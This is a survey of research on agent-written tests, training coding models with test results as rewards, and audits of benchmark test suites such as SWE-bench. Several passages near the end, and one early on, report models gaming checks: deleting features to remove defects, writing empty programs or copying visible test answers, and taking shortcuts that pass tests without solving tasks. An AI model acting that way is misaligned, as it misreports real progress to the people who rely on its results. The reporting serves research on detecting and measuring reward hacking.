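In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how much such tests matter. They ran a simple agent on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, and models varied widely in how often they wrote tests. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the bugs and fixed 74.4%, while GPT-5.2 wrote them for 2.4% and fixed 71.8%. The researchers then changed the instructions to encourage or discourage new test files.

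| Model | New instruction | Bugs fixed before | Bugs fixed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total did not change because it fixed 27 new bugs and no longer fixed 27 others. Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens without the tests. But both models that stopped writing tests did slightly worse, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi. The agents could still run the project's existing tests, so this experiment measures the value of writing new test files, not the value of running code.

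The contents of the files help explain the small effect. For each bug, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that printed a value and 5 that checked one. The other models also printed far more than they checked. Most of these "tests" showed what the program did and left the model to judge whether that was right.

Tests written by people can add information that the model lacks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests on the same project and varied whether they could see the human-written tests for earlier requests. Seeing the tests raised the success rates of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 4 to 5 percentage points. The tests protected existing features, but they also revealed names and conventions that the next request assumed. Some of the gain may have come from reading the tests rather than running them.

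An external check can also change what an agent counts as a repair. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked Anthropic's models to fix any problems in a proposed change to a program. Working alone, Fable removed the whole feature in 44 of 125 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Haiku in 13. Deleting the code removes the defect and literally satisfies the instruction. When the agents had an external checker that reported removed features, Fable deleted the feature in no runs, Sonnet in 2 and Haiku in 7.

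## Experiments that use tests as a training signal

The experiments so far used test results to improve single answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses them to improve the model itself.

### How the training works

Most recent systems use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, describe a version for code that repeats these steps:

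1. The model writes several programs for the same task.
2. Software runs each program on the task's tests.
3. A program that passes every test gets a reward of 1, and any other program gets 0.
4. The software compares each reward with the average of the group.
5. An update to the parameters makes the tokens of above-average programs more probable and those of below-average programs less probable.

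The size of the push depends on the program's advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes eight programs to find the second largest distinct number in a list, and the tests include [5, 5, 3] with 3 as the expected result. Only the two programs that remove duplicates pass. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.

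| Outcome | Programs | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2 | 1 | (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 |
| Fail | 6 | 0 | (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 |

A success counts for more when it is rare. If one of eight attempts passed, it would get an advantage of +2.65, but if seven passed, each would get only +0.38.

Every token in a program receives the same advantage, because the tests evaluate the program as a whole. The six failing programs also begin with `sorted(`, so they lower its probability even though it is good code. The two passing programs raise it by about the same amount, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding. The effects on the shared code roughly cancel, so the update mainly changes the probability of the call to `set`, where the programs differ. A cap on how far each update can move a token's probability keeps a few lucky programs from changing the model too much.

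If all eight programs fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The same happens if all eight pass. If [1, 2, 3] is the only test, both versions of the program pass, so training favors neither.

Useful tasks are therefore neither too hard nor too easy for the model. If it solves a task 5% of the time, about a third of its groups of eight attempts contain a pass. If it solves a task 0.1% of the time, fewer than one group in a hundred does, and nearly all the computation is wasted.

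### From CodeRL to coding agents

The use of tests as a training signal is older than GRPO. Le and colleagues' CodeRL (2022) trained a model according to whether its programs failed to compile, crashed, gave wrong outputs or passed their tests. The approach became much more common after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues credit R1 with popularising rewards from fixed rules instead of reward models that learn to imitate human judgement. However, DeepSeek gave few details of the programming tasks it used.

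R1's training focused on mathematics and competition programming, where each program is self-contained and easy to run. A bug in a large project is harder to use for training, because someone has to install the right versions of many libraries before any test will work. Later teams automated much of this work. *SWE-Universe* (2026) gives each code repository a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail. *CodeMidas* (2026) derives training tasks from the functions of existing source code. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used tasks built by experts. Their reward is the share of a task's target checks that pass, but it drops to zero if the agent breaks anything that worked before.

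| Training | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Universe* | SWE-Bench Multilingual | about 32% | 42.0% |
| *CodeMidas* | DeepSWE | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| *CodeMidas* | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.7% | 72.2% |
| Mehta and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Mehta and colleagues | DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
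| Mehta and colleagues | SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |

(DeepSWE is here a set of tasks, not the agent of the same name.)

These are large gains on benchmarks that the training tasks did not come from. Mehta and colleagues also found a significant improvement on task sets released after they collected their training data, so leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. *CodeMidas* made its agent's attempts longer, but the agent trained by Mehta and colleagues took 24% to 35% fewer steps on two of the benchmarks, so longer attempts don't explain all of the gains.

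Higher scores after training don't prove that the test results caused the gain. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) cites earlier work in which certain models improved even under random rewards. Experiments that change only the reward are more informative.

### A reward that runs no tests

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) avoided running large projects because of the resources it takes. They collected the history of 4.6 million GitHub repositories and extracted about 11 million usable pull requests, proposed changes that a project's developers discussed and accepted. From these they selected fixes for reported bugs. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct received each bug report and the full text of the relevant files, reasoned about the problem and wrote an edit.

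An edit in the wrong format got a reward of −1. Any other edit got a reward between 0 and 1 for how closely its text matched the developers' own fix, as measured by a standard Python text-comparison function. The training used GRPO, with 16 attempts at each bug.

Wei and colleagues measured the effect on repair alone by giving each model the files that needed changing and letting it write one edit for each bug in SWE-bench Verified. They also trained a version of Llama to imitate worked solutions that a model had written from the same pull requests, mixed with general coding and conversation data.

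| Model | Edits in the right format | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Trained by imitation | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained with SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement over the original model came from learning the format. About 44% of the original model's few well-formed edits were correct, compared with 36% for the model trained with SWE-RL, though the original may have produced well-formed edits mostly for easy bugs. The comparison with imitation is more informative, because both trained models had mastered the format and the SWE-RL model still fixed 5 percentage points more of the bugs.

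The paper's best-known result, a score of 41.0% on the same benchmark, relied on running code, but only after training. The model wrote 500 repairs for each bug, and the system picked one using up to 30 tests that the model had also written. With 20 repairs per bug, the score was 33.6%.

Although the training consisted only of bug fixes, Wei and colleagues found improvements elsewhere:

| Task | Original | Imitation | SWE-RL |
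|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using software libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, two versions) | 28.4 / 29.1 | 25.7 / 24.3 | 28.4 / 29.1 |
| Working out a program's input from its output | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Working out a program's output from its input | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
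| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The 10.5-point gain in mathematics shrinks to 2.8 points when the grader also accepts answers in another common format. A model trained by imitation predicted programs' output almost as well as one trained by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning wasn't necessary for that skill. Overall, the evidence of transfer is modest but real. Reinforcement learning lowered none of the scores, whereas imitation lowered several.

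Text similarity is a crude measure of whether a fix works. Suppose the developers' code for finding the second largest distinct number is `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. The same Python function scores the faulty `sorted(xs)[-2]` at 0.85, because only a few characters are missing, and the correct `max(x for x in xs if x < max(xs))` at 0.31. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring solutions that work equally well but look different.

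The reward does at least give partial credit for fixes that are close to the developers' fix. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the average reward stayed near zero throughout training and the model fixed fewer bugs. Both versions checked the same tasks against the same answers, so the result supports including continuous reward, the last property on Jason Wei's list.

SWE-RL therefore shows that models can be trained to write code using a signal other than execution. It replaces tests with an enormous public record of what programmers did, so it depends more on plentiful data than on the ability to run programs. Other fields also keep records of drafts and corrections, but a reward that compares a new answer with an old one will tend to pull the model towards the old one, even when a better answer exists.

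### How the quality of the tests affects learning

Many collections of programming problems have few tests per problem. In *Themis*, a 2026 conference paper, Ye, Liu and colleagues found that about 40% of the problems in TACO, a large collection of competition problems, had five or fewer. They built a system in which a model reads the problem and writes two programs, one that generates inputs and one that checks whether an input is allowed. The system then runs a known correct solution to get the expected outputs. With the best model they tried, the resulting tests caught 95.6% of a set of deliberately faulty programs, compared with 89.3% for the original tests.

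They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on different problems and tests. The table shows the share of problems it solved on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition problems.

| Training data | Solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 15.9% |
| 10,000 random problems from KodCode, a machine-written collection | 16.4% |
| 10,000 KodCode problems, without the easiest and least tested | 17.5% |
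| The filtered KodCode problems with tests from *Themis* | 19.4% |
| TACO problems with their original tests | 18.7% |
| TACO problems with tests from *Themis* | 20.1% |

On the random KodCode problems, the average reward quickly rose to nearly 1. The weak tests accepted almost everything the model wrote, so in most groups every solution passed, the advantages fell to nearly zero and the model hardly changed. False positives can therefore stop learning as well as misdirect it. The differences are only a few points and come from single training runs of a small model. Still, replacing the tests changed the result even when the problems came from the same collection, which is hard to explain if the content of the rewards doesn't matter.

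Ye and colleagues' method needs a correct solution to every problem. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and tests without these solutions. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and software runs every program on every test. Each problem also comes with some trusted tests. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and it counts as correct if it passes them all.

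The reward for a new test depends on how well it separates correct programs from wrong ones. If it accepts every correct program, it earns a point for each wrong program it rejects. If it rejects any correct program, it loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. Suppose that two programs correctly return 3 for [5, 5, 3] and two wrongly return 5:

| New test | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Reward |
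|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] should give 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| [5, 5, 3] should give 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | +2 |
| [5, 5, 3] should give 5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −2 |

A simpler reward gives a point to any test that accepts all the correct programs, so the useless first test would score the same as the useful second one. When Wang and colleagues tried this reward, wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests, compared with 36.5% under the full reward.

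Training the two skills together raised the accuracy of the tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The programs improved much less, by 5.3 points for a single attempt and 9.0 points when the model used its own tests to choose among 16 programs. Models may have had more to learn about writing tests. *ExecCritic* also found a large gain from training on tests for real bugs. The share of a model's tests that failed on the original program and passed on the repaired version rose from 22.2% to 39.6% with imitation and then to 62.2% with reinforcement learning.

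Wang and colleagues also trained a model using tests from another model that had been trained to write them, instead of trusted tests. After 150 steps, the model had improved about as much as one trained with the trusted tests. This could make training much cheaper, but the test-writing model had learned from trusted tests, and it wrote tests for competition problems, whose descriptions are unusually complete.

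### Verifiers that judge code by reading it

A model can also learn to judge programs without running them, which would help when running them is impossible or takes a lot of compute. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained such verifiers with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They gave each verifier a programming problem and two to five candidate programs, exactly one of which passed all the tests, and rewarded it for picking that one. The table shows how often the best version of each verifier chose correctly. Random guessing would succeed 32.1% of the time.

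| Candidates | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs fail more than half the tests | 49.6% | 74.8% | 88.0% |
| The same, but written by stronger models | 46.1% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Edited so that right programs look worse and wrong ones better | 41.0% | 65.0% | 83.7% |
| Wrong programs pass 70% to 90% of the tests | 40.7% | 53.1% | 66.8% |

The largest verifier is good at rejecting bad programs but picks a wrong one a third of the time when mistakes are subtle. As a model improves during training, more of its mistakes are likely to be subtle, so a verifier that only reads code may become less reliable. An ordinary test suite also misses subtle mistakes if it lacks the right inputs, but adding a test with those inputs fixes that permanently.

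Venkatkrishna and colleagues measured the verifiers' choices and rankings. They did not use the verifiers to train code-writing models, because the results of such training depend on many other things. Their method still requires running a great deal of code, since they labeled the right answers by running the programs. Once trained, a verifier may reduce the need to run code.

### Languages with little public code

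If tests can make up for a shortage of examples, reinforcement learning should help most in languages that models write poorly. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tested this on Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran. The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code, contains about 200 gigabytes of Python but only about 2 gigabytes each of Julia and Fortran.

Tests usually depend on a particular programming language, so training a model on a new one takes a lot of work. Agnostics avoids this by turning every task into a program that reads and prints text, so the same tests work in any language. To add a language, a developer writes a few lines that tell the software how to install and run it. Agnostics trained a separate copy of Qwen 3 4B for each language on 5,369 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt on a version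 of LiveCodeBench.

| Language | Qwen 3 4B before | Qwen 3 4B after | Qwen 3 32B, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 | 23 | 22 |
| Julia | 10 | 22 | 26 |
| R | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| OCaml | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Fortran | 0 | 15 | 1 |

In three of the languages, the small model matched or outperformed a model eight times its size. The gains were smaller on an easier benchmark, where the score for Lua rose from 61% to 64% and the score for Julia from 51% to 54%.

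The Fortran experiment is especially informative because the model started with almost no ability. Given about 170,000 attempts, as many as in training, the original model wrote only 158 programs that passed their tests, a success rate of 0.09%. As it improved during training, the model wrote about 11,400 passing programs. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also trained the model to imitate nearly 2,000 Fortran solutions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 solved 12% of the benchmark, but the model trained on its solutions solved only 3%, compared with 15% after reinforcement learning. A larger or better set of solutions might have narrowed the gap, since the researchers limited what they spent on generating them.

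But tests didn't fully replace data. The model had seen some Fortran in pre-training, and for OCaml and Fortran the researchers added advice to the training prompts, written by another model based on typical mistakes. They removed the advice for the final evaluation, but the model needed a few early successes during training to begin learning. Two smaller models didn't improve, perhaps because the problems were too hard. The method therefore seems to need enough data for the model to succeed occasionally, after which it can learn from tests much of what it would have learned from more examples.

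These results make it more likely that models struggle with esoteric languages partly because they haven't had this kind of training, and not only because there are few public examples.

### Whether training adds ability

A model that passes more tests after training may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to separate these possibilities. If training adds ability, the trained model should still solve more problems than the original model when each gets hundreds of attempts.

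The trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 95% of the time and never solves B.

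| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, average of A and B | 26% | 47.5% |
| Pass@256, average of A and B | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code when they tested two models that other teams had trained with programming problems. The coding results matter because a model can guess the right number in mathematics but is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. In both fields, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger one solved more problems than its original version, however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as then practised, makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but can also make them lose some.

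Later work has explained part of the loss. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes it mainly to problems like B, which the original model rarely solves. Training uses only a few attempts, so it can settle on a wrong approach before a correct one appears.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the decline in pass@256 doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it within 256 attempts is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. The researchers trained a small mathematics model for 20 rounds. Between rounds 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from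 75.2% to 70.6%.

They also found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would get no training signal from eight failures because it subtracts the average reward. A method that gives each failure a reward of −1 without subtracting the average can still make the failed approaches less likely, which leaves more probability for approaches the model hasn't tried.

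The clearest evidence of new ability comes from programming. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tapes they carry, into a small programming language. The game's solutions had existed only as images, so no model could have read programs in this language. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every problem in 128 attempts.

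Training made no progress when the model was rewarded only for passing all the tests, because every attempt failed. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but the model still almost never solved a whole puzzle. They switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, starting from the partly trained model. For about 450 steps, it still solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%, and it also solved new puzzles from the same family.

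The original model failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. This doesn't prove that it could never succeed, but if its chance had been even one in a thousand, it should have succeeded about a dozen times in those 12,800 attempts. The final result is therefore hard to describe as only an improvement in reliability. The experiment also supports the prediction that partial credit makes a checkable task easier to learn, because the puzzles and tests were the same under both rewards and only the version that began with partial credit succeeded.

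Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried giving partial credit to programs that ran without errors but gave wrong outputs, and to programs that passed only the tests shown to the model. But the model tended to exploit these rewards by writing empty programs or copying answers from the visible tests. In further experiments by Sun and colleagues, trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and combine skills, but they did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

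Some of the disagreement comes from treating reliability and ability as separate things. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. It can then do a task that was out of reach without having learned any new kind of step.

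By the standard of Yue and colleagues, training in Fortran only made an existing ability more reliable, because the original model could already write a correct program about once in a thousand attempts. But that ability was practically useless to someone who needed a Fortran program. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also had a model classify the mistakes in OCaml programs from before and after training. The share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The trained model had therefore learned a good deal about OCaml's formal syntax from tests that checked only outputs.

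Studies still disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or mainly improves how it selects among answers it could already produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can take a model beyond its original abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) studied arithmetic and found that training changed which answers a model gave without reshaping how it represented reasoning errors internally. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that training mostly improves selection on tasks where the model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability.

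Most of these experiments used small models that wrote a single answer to a mathematics or competition problem. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might give different results. Mehta and colleagues' agent, which rose from 0.0% to 7.6% on Terminal-Bench 4, could be an example. But those are pass@1 scores, and the original version would have scored about zero even if it had a very small chance of solving each task. Researchers would have to give that version hundreds of attempts at the same tasks to find out whether the agent gained new abilities.

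## Audits of tests and proofs: what a pass establishes

Nearly every result on repair and training so far depends on test suites, which supplied the rewards and usually the final scores. If those suites often accept incorrect programs or reject correct ones, models learn from a noisier signal than the scores suggest, and some of the measured progress may be false. Several groups have therefore checked how reliably the suites judge programs.

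### More tests for the same problems

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used a tool called EvalPlus to raise the average number of tests per HumanEval problem from 9.6 to 764.1. For each problem, ChatGPT read the reference solution and proposed about 30 inputs, including awkward cases. Software then varied these inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and ran the reference solution on each to get the expected result.

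GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the new ones, and nearly all of the other 25 models also scored lower. The ranking also changed. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored below ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3% to 73.2%) but above it on the new ones (67.1% to 63.4%).

In one problem, a program had to return the distinct values that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the values and then turned them into a set to remove duplicates, but a set doesn't keep its items in order. The order happened to come out right for the few short lists in the original tests.

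The choice of inputs mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues selected a smaller suite, averaging 16.1 tests per problem, on which GPT-4 scored 78.0%, close to its score on the full set. But they could select those tests only after generating hundreds of candidates and running them on many faulty programs.

The audit also found 18 defects in the reference solutions to the 164 problems. One solution, meant to recognise valid dates, rejected the 31st of every month. Its condition had the form `A and B or C`, which Python interprets as `(A and B) or C`, but the problem called for `A and (B or C)`. Python's grammar gave the line only one meaning, but it wasn't the one the programmer intended, and none of the original tests exposed the mistake.

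### Screening real bug reports

In SWE-bench, an agent tries to repair a bug that a project's developers have already fixed, and hidden tests grade its change to the code. Some tests fail before the official fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and check that the agent's change hasn't broken anything else. The project's developers wrote most of these tests to confirm their own fix, not to judge every possible fix.

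OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had overly vague descriptions, and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and drew the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. OpenAI acknowledges that these percentages probably overstate how many tasks were unusable, because one developer's objection was enough to remove a task.

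In one task, a user had reported that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required the repaired function to issue a warning in the exact words the developers had settled on in a discussion that the agent couldn't see.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the screened one. Easier tasks may explain part of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. The research group Epoch AI points out that the screening left a biased sample of real work, with clearly written reports and unambiguous solutions. It adds that an experienced engineer could complete around 90% of the fixes in under an hour. High scores on SWE-bench Verified are therefore better evidence of skill at easily checked programming than of skill at programming in general.

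### Wrong patches that pass

Screening for unfair tests does little to catch tests that are too weak. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier estimates. In one study, 12.75% of 251 patches from an early GPT-4 agent were wrong but passed. In another, on SWE-bench Verified, an average of 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems were wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) got a higher figure by deliberately searching for weaknesses in the tests. Its software first traced which lines of code affect the official fix or depend on it, and a model wrote tests for any of those lines that the existing suite never ran. A model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the original tests, and the system added tests to reject any that also passed the new ones.

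The method strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. Of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests.

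One of the faults concerned a change to how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The program's launcher accepts only text, so the official fix converts every password to text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed. It is unclear whether all 25 should fail, because the request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords of other types.

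Stricter tests can introduce new errors. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests tied to details of the official fix. They revised or removed those tests. The 19.8% is still an estimate because it relies partly on models' judgements about which patches are equivalent to the official one.

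### Right patches that fail

False negatives, where tests reject a correct patch, are harder to prove. A single wrong patch that passes shows that a test suite is too weak, but a patch that fails may be wrong or unfairly rejected, and somebody has to compare it with an informal description of the task to find out which.

OpenAI audited by hand 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of the official implementation. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. The 138 tasks were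 the ones most likely to be faulty, and the flawed ones make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

Some models passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one task, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not mention. GPT-5.2 named the setting in its written reasoning and gave roughly the right Django version for it. Every frontier model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. A model may therefore pass an unfair test because its training data included the project's history.

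OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken because their tests are too strict or too weak, or their prompts are vague or misleading. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones.

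In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) automated the search for unfair tests, meaning tests that could reject a reasonable, correct fix by a competent developer. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests but not the official fix. A task was flagged only if both models judged its tests unfair. On tasks already known to be fair or unfair, the pair flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks.

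The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others. The gap might exist because flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests for those tasks and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% then passed. Some of these may be wrong, because loosening a test can also let bad patches through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, which gives a rough idea of how often bad patches get through.

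Counting the newly accepted patches would raise each agent's score by 7 to 12 percentage points, while the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points. The two corrections partly cancel in a benchmark score, but not in training, where each wrong verdict rewards an incorrect patch or penalizes a correct one. *The Verification Horizon* reports that after the Qwen Team removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, training produced better results on two benchmarks and similar results on a third.

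Coding agents also tend to write verifiers that are too strict. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a verifier from each task's description and starting files, then compared its verdicts with official verdicts they had checked for reliability. The working verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions.

Tests therefore check code less reliably than the usual contrast with prose implies. Models trained on such tests still improved, so a training signal can be useful without being perfect. Automatic checking also makes grading errors easier to reduce. Once Yu and colleagues had better tests, they could regrade thousands of old patches without anyone rereading them.

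### What maintainers would accept

A real project's maintainers decide which patches to accept, and passing the tests is only one condition. METR (2026) paid four maintainers, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 patches by AI models ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The review also included 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

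To allow for this disagreement among people, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%, so a 34% rate became a score of 50%. On this scale, scores based on maintainers' decisions still averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so the tests had missed ordinary errors. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

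The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do, and suggests that better instructions might close much of it. All the models are also at least a year old. But if a model needed better instructions to write acceptable code, it had evidently not learned to do so by default, which is what one would expect if its training rewarded passing tests and little else.

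METR found much less evidence of unfair tests than the other audits did. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found a valid patch for only one task. The sample is small, and a maintainer may reject a working patch for its style, so this result doesn't rule out the higher estimates.

### Passing without solving the task

A model can also pass a test by exploiting it instead of doing the work, which is called reward hacking. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured this with coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so every pass is cheating. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. But an impossible task may provoke cheating that a model wouldn't attempt on an ordinary one, so the result doesn't show how common reward hacking is elsewhere.

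The Qwen Team measured it on ordinary tasks. The team trained one version of its Qwen-Turbo model with tests as the reward, and another with an added monitor that examined the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts. Between rounds of training, a reviewing agent looked for new kinds of shortcut, and the team added them to the monitor's list. The table shows average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The last two rows are from *The Verification Horizon*, and the first row is their sum.

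| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Passed, using a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed, with no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |

The first model's test pass rate was nearly 8 points higher than the second's, but its legitimate success rate was about 20 points lower. Late in its training, its legitimate success rate fell sharply, while its pass rate could remain high.

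The same monitor guided the training and counted the shortcuts, so any shortcut it missed would appear in the last row as a legitimate success. The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% shows that the model almost stopped taking shortcuts that the monitor could detect. The rise in the last row is better evidence of real improvement, but it could include some undetected shortcuts.

Better test cases can't prevent hacks that exploit the way a benchmark runs its tests. Zhang and colleagues cite a demonstration in which one such hack scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task.

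### From tests to proofs

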